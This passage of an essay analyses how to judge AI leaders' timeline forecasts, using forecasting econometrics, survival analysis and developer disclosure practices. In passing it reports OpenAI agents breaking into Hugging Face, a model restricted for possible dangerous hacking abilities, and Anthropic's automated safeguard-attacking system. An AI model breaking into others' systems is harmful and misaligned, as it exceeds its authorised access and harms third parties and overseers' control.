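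Other figures in the announcement measure activity more than ability. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The total includes time agents spend on tasks they fail to complete.

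Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. The objection is fair, although the company published the intervention rate that critics use against it. It also reported that high-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents produced. OpenAI's figures support the claim that its agents do useful research work, but they can't show whether the company met its deadline, because there was no exact test for meeting it.

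### Slightly too optimistic?

Todd concluded in October 2026 that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. He writes that a reader who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Most other forecasters had expected too little progress, so in his view the leaders were more accurate than their reputation suggests. The 90% claim fits his rule if it is judged by Anthropic's merged code, since AI's share of that code passed 80% within 14 months.

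The same leaders can look much worse on a scorecard. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five public predictions, of which only one had come true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included Amodei's 90% claim, Musk's date of 2025 and Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. These results are compatible with Todd's, because a scorecard counts an event that arrives after 14 months instead of six as a miss, even if someone who expects AI to change the world within a few years would consider that a small delay.

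The scorecard also selects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be unusually bold. jessicata found that most of the predictions about 2025 in her collection had overestimated AI, but warned of a similar selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI.

Todd's rule describes errors that are small in months but large compared with the forecasts. A six-month forecast that comes true after 12 months took twice as long as predicted. The rule also leaves unclear how to adjust longer forecasts. OpenAI set its March 2028 deadline for an automated researcher 29 months in advance. If leaders' forecasts run up to a year late, the researcher should arrive by March 2029. If they can take up to three times as long as stated, it could arrive as late as January 2033.

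Todd also judged the leaders during a period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who always predicts fast progress will look good. The same person could look very bad in a slower period. Similarly, the rules that lowered interest-rate forecasts looked good while rates were falling.

### Dates that move and dates that stay

Many critics take a moving date as a sign of marketing, but a rational forecaster's date can also recede, as the hazard-rate calculations showed. Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were at most about a year away, and he has begun to do something similar with AI. In 2024 he expected AI smarter than any single human in 2025. The next year, he said it might come in 2025 and would come in 2026 "for sure". If 2026 ends without such a system, the hazard-rate argument won't excuse his forecast, because he called it certain.

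The case against Amodei is weaker. In August 2023 he expected a system that would seem well educated in conversation within two or three years. In January 2025 he again gave two or three years, but for a system that would outperform almost everyone at almost everything. Some readers found it suspicious that the predicted wait was the same 17 months later. If the first forecast was about right, as Patel thinks, Amodei moved on to a harder goal instead of postponing the old one. A critic could still object that "human-level" always seems to refer to something a couple of years away.

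Since then, the date for the harder goal has stayed at 2026 or 2027. A second essay from Redwood Research, written in late 2025, proposed that the forecast would be clearly wrong if, by July 2027, AI obviously could not automate AI research, most remote work in other sciences or most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The essay gave powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of about 6%, mainly because progress would have to be much faster than existing trends.

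The essay extrapolated METR's trend to forecast that AI would complete 16-hour tasks about half the time by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level when METR evaluated it in March, so the sceptical forecast was at least nine months too late on this measure. Amodei's date has not yet passed. Fast progress on software tasks doesn't show that AI will soon match Nobel Prize winners in biology, but the gap between his date and the sceptics' has narrowed. In November, the AI Futures Project forecast roughly even odds that something similar would arrive by his date.

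In autumn 2024, Hassabis said AGI could come in as little as ten years, and by January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away. Taken at face value, these statements moved his date at least four years earlier within a few months. His standard for AGI is also unusually demanding. According to jessicata, he wants AI to invent hypotheses as important as relativity, not just prove existing ones, so solving famous mathematical problems would not be enough.

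Legg has long given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In 2025 he noted that this "now means a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years", as quoted by jessicata. Keeping the same date can require a forecaster to update a good deal on new evidence. Suppose Legg originally gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and a hypothetical 20% chance by 2025. Once 2025 passed without AGI, his chance for 2028 would fall to 37.5%, because only 30 of the remaining 80 percentage points fall by then. To return to 50%, he would need evidence about 1.7 times as likely if AGI comes by 2028 as if it comes later.

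We can't tell from Legg's unchanged date of 2028 whether he took recent progress into account or repeated an old number. Recent progress could easily be strong enough to justify keeping the date, but he would also have said 2028 if he were only repeating himself.

### When being late costs more than being early

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, use a simple formula for asymmetric loss. Applied to dates, it makes a forecaster's loss

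α × (date error)² if the event comes later than she said, and

(1 − α) × (date error)² if it comes earlier.

The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how a forecaster weighs giving a date that is too early against giving one that is too late. At α = ½, she minds both mistakes equally and should publish her mean date. If α is lower, she minds giving a date that is too late more than one that is too early. A company leader might feel this way if investors reward early dates and forgive delays.

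At the best date to publish, moving it slightly earlier would save as much from one kind of error as it would cost from the other. This happens when

α × average lateness = (1 − α) × average earliness,

where each average covers all possible outcomes and counts zero when the error goes the other way. Lateness then makes up a share 1 − α of the average size of her errors, and earliness makes up the share α. Subtracting the two gives the optimal shift:

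published date = mean date − (1 − 2α) × average size of the date error.

Suppose she thinks an event is equally likely to come in 2028 or 2032. Her mean date is 2030. If dates that are too late are three times as bad for her as dates that are too early, α is 0.25 and she should publish 2029. The event will then come one year earlier or three years later than she said. The average size of her error is two years, and the one-year shift in her date equals half of that.

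If she is less certain, and thinks the event will come in 2026 or 2034, she should publish 2028. Her mean date is the same, but the shift is twice as large. Asymmetric loss therefore implies that exaggeration should shrink as an event becomes easier to predict. It also complicates the cyclical test, because if AI booms make the future harder to predict, a rational forecaster whose incentives stay the same will make larger average errors in booms.

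Elliott and colleagues tested this idea on 108 US professionals who had forecast economic growth for at least 20 quarters. Ninety of these underpredicted growth on average. A standard test that assumed symmetric loss found significant bias in 29 of them. When the researchers let α vary by forecaster, the share who failed a test of rationality fell to about 5% with most sets of data, the rate expected by chance.

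Most of the estimated values of α were between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, predicting too much growth is treated as one and a half times as bad as predicting too little, which seems a modest difference. In a separate, very small sample, tests rejected the joint assumption of rationality and symmetric loss for six of 15 forecasters at banks and none of six academics. This fits the idea that employers' interests affect forecasts, though Elliott and colleagues caution that their tests often can't detect irrational forecasters in samples this small.

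For any average error, some value of α will make it look rational. The test can reject rationality only because it requires the same α to explain several patterns at once, such as the average error and its relation to earlier errors. If a forecaster ignores useful information, these patterns will usually imply different values of α. AI leaders have too few resolved predictions for this test.

Still, Todd's rule doesn't look like modest asymmetric loss. If "six months" means six to 18, the errors are never negative, so the average error equals the average absolute error and α has to be zero. A leader with that α would care only about avoiding dates that are too late. This may be an accident, since the rule roughly summarizes a few related events. It could also mean that leaders often state the earliest date they consider plausible, which would explain why they use "could" and "may" so often.

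### Competing for attention

Competition can also distort a forecast, even if the forecaster has no preference for early or late dates. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), the economists David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum studied forecasters who gain publicity by being the most accurate in a given period. If they all give the most likely answer, each gains little by being right, because they share the credit.

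Competing for a prize can lead forecasters with the same beliefs to publish different forecasts. In a hypothetical contest, ten forecasters agree that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030, 30% in 2028 and 10% in 2035. Those who name the correct year split a prize. If all ten say 2030, each can expect 6% of the prize. One who switches to 2028 would have a 30% chance of winning it alone, so others will switch too. They stop switching when six say 2030, three say 2028 and one says 2035, because each then expects 10%.

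Laster and his co-authors found that forecasters at independent firms, who depend most on publicity, strayed further from the consensus than forecasters at banks and industrial companies. A startup founder who gives an extreme date may have a similar motive. But the theory predicts extremely late dates as well as early ones, so it can't by itself explain why leaders would err mostly in one direction. Publicity probably favours the early extreme, since a prediction of AGI next year would attract more attention than a prediction of AGI in 2080.

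Reputation can instead push forecasts together. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, 2006) compares this with a contest that has one winner, in which forecasters exaggerate how far their own information differs from everyone else's. Forecasters who mainly want to seem well informed, and whose audience takes their forecasts at face value, move them towards what people already expected. An audience that understands this will discount the forecasts, and in equilibrium the forecasts become vague instead of one-sided. A forecaster in that position might naturally say "a few years".

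### Money and regulation

Fundraising gives AI companies an obvious reason to announce early dates. OpenAI set its two research goals on the day it completed a restructuring that would make it easier to raise capital, as Bellan noted. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated, and the first goal was due less than a year later, a risky choice for a company that only wants publicity.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who warned about AI gave the companies free publicity by declaring AGI imminent, and made them rich on a promise not yet delivered. This would explain why a company might tolerate frightening predictions about its own product. It doesn't show that the people making these predictions were insincere, and Marcus thinks most of them meant well.

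Regulation gives companies a reason to exaggerate how near or how distant AGI is. A government may impose strict rules if it believes that AI will soon outperform most people. Companies that want to avoid such rules therefore benefit from saying AGI is distant, while companies that want them, whether for safety or because they might burden competitors, benefit from saying it is close.

The leading AI companies now often predict fast progress while asking for restraint. Fortune (2026) observed in June that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion while urging an industry-wide pause. (Anthropic had said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did.) In September, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn,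 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Such statements may suggest to investors that a company is about to become very valuable, and to politicians that it needs supervision.

People with a commercial interest in AI don't always predict AGI soon. Gizmodo reports that Benioff, whose company sells AI products, compared the excitement about AGI to hypnosis. Companies can also have reasons not to exaggerate. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's plan for reducing catastrophic risks depends partly on people trusting what it says about AI's abilities. A reader who knows only that a forecaster has a stake in AI can't tell in which direction or by how much to correct the forecast.

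### Private information and control

Economic forecasters and their critics mostly see the same statistics, but AI developers have information that nobody else has. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Outsiders learned the result later and still can't examine most of the work behind it.

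Private information may explain much of AI company leaders' success with short deadlines. If a company says it will have a system in six months, it may already have a prototype. Nobody has a prototype of a system five years away, so accuracy over six months is weak evidence of accuracy about AGI. Any advantage the leaders have over outside forecasters should also shrink over longer horizons.

Unlike economists forecasting growth, AI developers also partly control the outcome they predict. OpenAI, for example, could assign more staff and computing power to building its research intern as the deadline approached. A company's deadline for its own product is therefore a plan as well as a forecast, and its errors should be smaller than those in predictions about the whole industry. Musk's forecast about AI in general missed, while OpenAI declared its own goal met on time. Two cases are too few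 to establish a pattern, especially since OpenAI judged its own result.

A developer can also delay the outcome it forecasts. In July 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, Astra's share of computing power in the workloads OpenAI studied fell by 59%, but researchers ran other models on the freed chips, which replaced about 85% of the lost use, according to OpenAI. Slowing one model may therefore not delay a company's overall progress by much. If OpenAI misses its March 2028 deadline after a longer pause, readers judging the forecast will need to know whether it assumed such a pause.

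Finally, developers define and measure many of the outcomes they predict. Amodei's 90% can refer to merged lines or to all useful code, and OpenAI chose its own definition of an intern. Anthropic and OpenAI also use AI to judge how often their AI succeeds. Such measurements may be honest and still favour the company, because a company with several reasonable ways to count can choose one after seeing the results. Outsiders can check for this only if the companies publish enough detail. When Naam compared benchmarks with real work, he could say little about Anthropic because it had not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

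## How to test a published timeline

Amodei's forecast about AI-written code was hard to grade because nobody had settled beforehand whose code would count. A researcher who wants to test a timeline fairly should settle such things before she sees the outcomes. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the question. Write down the event, any conditions (such as no deliberate slowdown) and who will decide whether it has happened.
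2. Collect every statement the forecaster made about the event in a chosen period, including the dull ones.
3. Record the full probability distribution if the forecaster gave one. Otherwise note whether the date was a median, a most likely year or an earliest plausible date.
4. Compute a benchmark forecast for each forecast date, using only the data available then.
5. Score the forecaster and the benchmark in the same way. Absolute errors suit medians, squared errors suit means, and Brier scores suit probabilities.
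6. Run the tests, having written down the choice of tests and thresholds before step 5.

Who runs the test matters as much as how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that outside testers often get much lower scores than developers do for the same models. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only when the company announced o3's score. A question about the best FrontierMath score should therefore name the organisation that must run the test. It should also name a replacement test, since leading tests often saturate within two years.

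A company leader who says "2027" in twenty interviews in the same month has made one forecast. Two people should separately convert each statement into a date, ideally without knowing what happened later, because a critic who knows that a prediction failed may read "could" as "will".

Some statements can't be scored. Anthropic writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it is "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. Nothing that happens in 2027 could prove this wrong. A researcher should count such statements and report the number, because someone who makes mostly unscorable predictions can look very accurate on the few that can be scored.

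### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | How the errors behave | Would a correction have helped at the time? | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | No lasting direction | No | Misses on both sides as more questions resolve |
| Fault of judgement | Same sign and similar size for years | Yes, and it keeps helping | The same error in private forecasts |
| Learning | Same sign at first, then smaller | Not reliably | Revisions that follow the news |
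| Incentives | Last as long as the incentive does | Yes, until the incentive changes | Public forecasts that differ from private or paid ones |
| Changed process | Cluster after a break, then fade | Not at the break, perhaps briefly afterwards | People with different methods all miss at once |

A short record will often fit more than one row. Suppose a forecaster's errors begin in 2024, all have the same sign and shrink by 2026. Either AI progress changed in 2024 and she took two years to notice, or she had never known the pace and was learning it. The researcher can check whether the old trend fitted the earlier data well. If it did, the first explanation is more likely. Neither explanation makes the forecaster biased, so which one is right may not matter much for judging her.

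If the record contains probabilities, comparing movement with uncertainty reduction can also help identify a fault. According to Augenblick and Rabin, overreaction and neglect of older evidence both produce too much movement. Underreaction produces too little, as does a strong enough tendency to interpret news as support for existing beliefs.

Incentives are the hardest explanation to test. Paying people for accurate private forecasts and comparing those with their public ones is unlikely to work well, because a prize of a few thousand dollars won't matter to a founder whose shares are worth billions, and a payment due in 2040 is too distant to motivate much effort. Employees may be better subjects. A company could randomly assign its research staff to forecast either under their own names or anonymously. Because the assignment is random, a large gap between the two groups' median forecasts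 would be good evidence that people adjust what they say for an audience.

### Thirty questions that count as two

Suppose 24 of 30 questions about AI resolve faster than their median forecasts. A sign test treats each question as a fair coin toss, and the chance of 24 or more heads is about 0.0007. This looks like strong evidence that the forecaster expects too little progress.

The test assumes that the questions are independent. If any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as

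effective sample = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is 30/(1 + 29 × 0.5) = 30/15.5, or about 2. Two questions can't reject anything, because two fair coins both land heads a quarter of the time.

Such a correlation could come from uncertainty about which of the two trends described earlier will hold. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each question has an 85% chance of resolving before its median date if progress is fast and a 15% chance if it is slow. Each median is calibrated, since the overall chance is 50%, but the correlation between questions is about 0.5. A forecaster with these beliefs would assign about a 42% chance to 24 or more of the 30 questions resolving early.

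A correlation of only 0.1 between questions reduces the effective sample to about 8. The result is then roughly as surprising as getting at least six heads in eight coin tosses, which happens 14% of the time. Adding questions from the same period barely helps. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, a thousand questions provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones.

More periods do help. If six periods each had 30 questions and the same share resolved early, the effective sample would be about 12, and the result would be like getting ten heads in twelve tosses, which has a 2% chance. But this holds only if the periods are independent of one another, and successive years of a single AI boom are not.

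The researcher also can't measure the correlation from one period, because a common shock and a bias both push all the errors in the same direction. With several periods, she can see how much the average error varies between them. Eva and Winkler faced a similar problem when they tested many people's forecasts of the same economy. In their simulations, they drew a quarter at random and then drew individual errors from within it, which kept errors from the same quarter together. The researcher could do the same with AI forecasts, using years instead of quarters, although she would have very few years.

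Comparing the forecaster with a benchmark removes part of the shock, since a surprising breakthrough makes both of them miss. If F is her forecast, B is the benchmark and y is the outcome, the difference between their squared errors is

(y − F)² − (y − B)² = (B − F)(2y − F − B).

A breakthrough changes the outcome y, and the gap between the forecaster's prediction F and the benchmark B multiplies the effect on the comparison. If F and B are close, the breakthrough makes little difference. If she is always well below the benchmark, one fast year will make her look worse on every question, so the effective sample is again tiny.

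### Stretching a developer's deadlines

A reader who thinks a developer's deadlines are always too early can test this by correcting them with a stretch factor, which is the actual wait divided by the stated wait. A product promised in 6 months that takes 9 has a factor of 1.5. The reader estimates the factor from deadlines that resolved before the developer announced the next ones, applies it to those later deadlines, and checks whether the corrected dates are closer to the actual dates than the originals were.

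In an invented example, a developer's first three products were due in 6, 12 and 8 months and took 9, 15 and 16. They took 1.5, 1.25 and 2 times as long as planned, a median factor of 1.5. The developer then announces four more products.

| Later deadline | Stated wait | Corrected wait | Actual wait | Original error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 months | 15 months | 14 months | +4 | −1 |
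| B | 6 months | 9 months | 7 months | +1 | −2 |
| C | 12 months | 18 months | 20 months | +8 | +2 |
| D | 18 months | 27 months | 21 months | +3 | −6 |

The squared errors add up to 90 for the original dates and 45 for the corrected ones, but the whole gain comes from deadline C. Without C, the totals are 26 and 41, so the reader would have done better to use the developer's original dates.

The result also depends on the scale used to measure errors. If the researcher measures them as ratios instead of months (squaring the logarithm of the actual wait divided by the predicted wait), the correction reduces them by 66% with C and still by 18% without it. She could pick the scale that supports her view unless she had to choose it in advance.

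A correction that keeps working is evidence of bias, but it doesn't show whether the bias comes from judgement or incentives. If the correction stops working because the developer's later deadlines are about right, the developer has probably learned, or has moved on to easier targets. A correction factor estimated from six-month deadlines may be useless for a five-year deadline. With enough data, the researcher could estimate a fixed delay and a proportional one separately.

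No AI developer has published enough resolved deadlines for this test. Suppose a developer typically takes 1.5 times as long as it forecasts, and about two-thirds of its individual ratios of actual to forecast time fall between 0.9 and 2.5. A researcher would need roughly 14 independent deadlines just to have an 80% chance of showing that the developer tends to be late. Eva and Winkler required at least 80 periods of data before they tested a correction. They took their standard from finance, where rules that seemed to predict share returns mostly failed when researchers tested them using only the data an investor would have had.

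### Deadlines still open

Most predictions about advanced AI have not resolved. Leaving them out makes a developer look more punctual than it is, because predictions about milestones that arrive early resolve first. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which counts those patients as having lived at least until the trial ended.

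Suppose a developer made six predictions on the same day, 18 months ago.

| Prediction | Stated wait | What has happened | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | Arrived after 8 months | 0.8 |
| 2 | 12 months | Arrived after 12 months | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10 months | Arrived after 15 months | 1.5 |
| 4 | 36 months | Still open | At least 0.5 |
| 5 | 15 months | Still open | At least 1.2 |
| 6 | 9 months | Still open | At least 2.0 |

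The median of the three resolved factors is 1.0, so the developer seems perfectly punctual.

The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard form of survival analysis, uses all six. It moves up through the factors and asks, at each arrival, how many predictions were still open and under observation at that point:

- At 0.8 there are five, because prediction 4 has been followed only to 0.5. One arrives, which leaves an estimated 4/5, or 80%, still open.
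- At 1.0 there are four. One arrives, leaving 3/4 of the 80%, or 60%.
- At 1.5 there are two, because prediction 5 has been followed only to 1.2. One arrives, leaving half of the 60%, or 30%.

The share still open first falls below half at a factor of 1.5, which is therefore the estimated median, so the developer is typically late by half the stated wait. Six cases are far too few to trust this number, but a rise from 1.0 is to be expected.

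The method assumes that predictions we stop observing early would have turned out like the rest. Here we stopped observing the prediction with the longest deadline first, so the estimate is wrong if long deadlines slip more than short ones. Withdrawn goals are a bigger problem, because a developer is more likely to abandon a goal that it expects to miss. The researcher can repeat the calculation treating every withdrawn goal as very late, and see whether the conclusion still holds.

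Open questions are easier to handle if the forecaster gave probabilities. Suppose she gave each of 20 milestones a 35% chance of arriving by today. She should expect seven to have arrived, and the researcher can compare that with the actual count without dropping the milestones that are still open. If 12 have arrived, the count is 2.3 standard deviations above what she expected if the milestones are independent, but only 0.7 if the correlation between each pair is 0.5.

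### What forecasters would have to publish

Augenblick and Rabin's result on expected values implies that a single date is nearly useless for these tests. A forecaster should publish a dated distribution, such as the years by which she thinks an event has a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of happening, along with her probability that it never happens.

A forecaster should also name intermediate milestones and state in advance how each would change her mind, so that critics can tell how far she ought to move. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that could serve, though as triggers for rethinking policy: AI that completes software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Suppose she gives AGI a 40% chance by 2032 and thinks the first milestone has an even chance of arriving by 2028. She writes that her probability will be 60% if it arrives by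 then and 20% if it doesn't, which average to her current 40%, as they should. If the milestone arrives and she moves only to 45%, she has to point to other news that explains the lower figure.

For each revision, the forecaster should state how much of the change came from new data, how much from changes to the model, and how much from changes to the definition of the event. "Two years earlier, one of them because we lowered the threshold" is much more useful than a new date with a list of reasons. Someone with no stake in the answer should decide when the event has happened. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and the same rule makes sense for judges.

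### Who publishes this already

The EU comes closest to requiring developers to forecast their progress and record their revisions. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, developers who sign up commit to estimating when they will have a model above the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Each time they update the framework containing the estimate, they have to add a dated log of what changed and why.

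These estimates would supply much of the record a researcher needs but would leave gaps. Developers may give a range without a probability, and nobody can score "2027 to 2029" without knowing whether it is meant to hold half the time or nearly always. Developers also define the risk tiers themselves. The Act's confidentiality rules cover what they send to the EU's AI Office, so outsiders may never see the full estimates.

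The AI Office could act as judge, since it receives the frameworks. However, when the chapter came out, the experts who led its drafting warned that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a foresight unit. Signatories have discussed combining their estimates into an industry-wide view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a report on a digital-policy site. That might give a better forecast, but if every company then adjusts its own estimate to the combined one, the dozen forecasts will be nearly the same. CADE's summary of the next meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), covers other subjects.

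Outside the EU code, the practice seems rare. METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework with a section for estimated timelines. But such estimates are not among the nine common elements listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares policies from twelve developers. Another review of twelve developers, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them.

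Anthropic's roadmap is a useful model because it has target dates and a public log of changes, although it mostly covers the company's own safety work rather than AI progress in general. In May 2026 Anthropic moved one deadline for security research from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that it had shifted people to a more urgent goal. In October, ahead of the January 2027 target, it reported that it had finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards. The system had matched or beaten the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, which is the kind of result an outsider could check.

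Other entries show why an outside judge would help. Anthropic wrote on 19 October that it had "broadly achieved" the delayed security goal, but it gave no completion date and had put little work into the physical controls. It retired an alignment goal after doing less of one part than it had intended. The company is fairly open about these shortfalls. In its safety policy, it calls the roadmap items public goals that it will "openly grade", not firm commitments. It also gives the unredacted roadmap to its full-time staff and board, so a judge with access to both versions could check whether the public dates match the internal ones.

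The forecasting groups cover other parts of the list. LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, and the AI Futures Project publishes distributions and the reasons for them. No organisation discussed here combines full distributions, advance statements about milestones, itemised revisions and an independent judge.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even a perfect record may not show forecasting skill, because a published forecast can change what happens, and its error then partly reflects people's reactions to it. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, became a target for the whole chip industry. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they missed the curve. Its accuracy is therefore poor evidence that Moore could have predicted a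 technology whose makers had never heard his forecast. A frightening AI forecast could have the opposite effect if a government responded by slowing development, which would make the predicted date look too early.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving sealed forecasts to the judge, who publishes them after the outcome is known. A sealed forecast can't attract investors or alarm government ministers, but it also can't help anyone prepare, so sealing suits short-term milestones better than forecasts of AGI. Sealing also doesn't stop a developer from working harder to meet its own deadline, which is a reason to score a developer's predictions about its own products separately from its predictions about the rest of the industry.

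The alternative is a conditional forecast, such as "2029 if no government imposes a pause". Sarma and colleagues favour conditional questions because they show decision-makers what difference a policy might make. If a pause occurs, the researcher can record only that the event had not happened by that day, as medical researchers do for patients who have not had the event when a trial ends. But governments are most likely to impose a pause when AI is advancing quickly, so pauses would tend to interrupt the cases in which the event was about to happen. Survival analysis would then overestimate the typical wait, and accurate forecasts would look too early.
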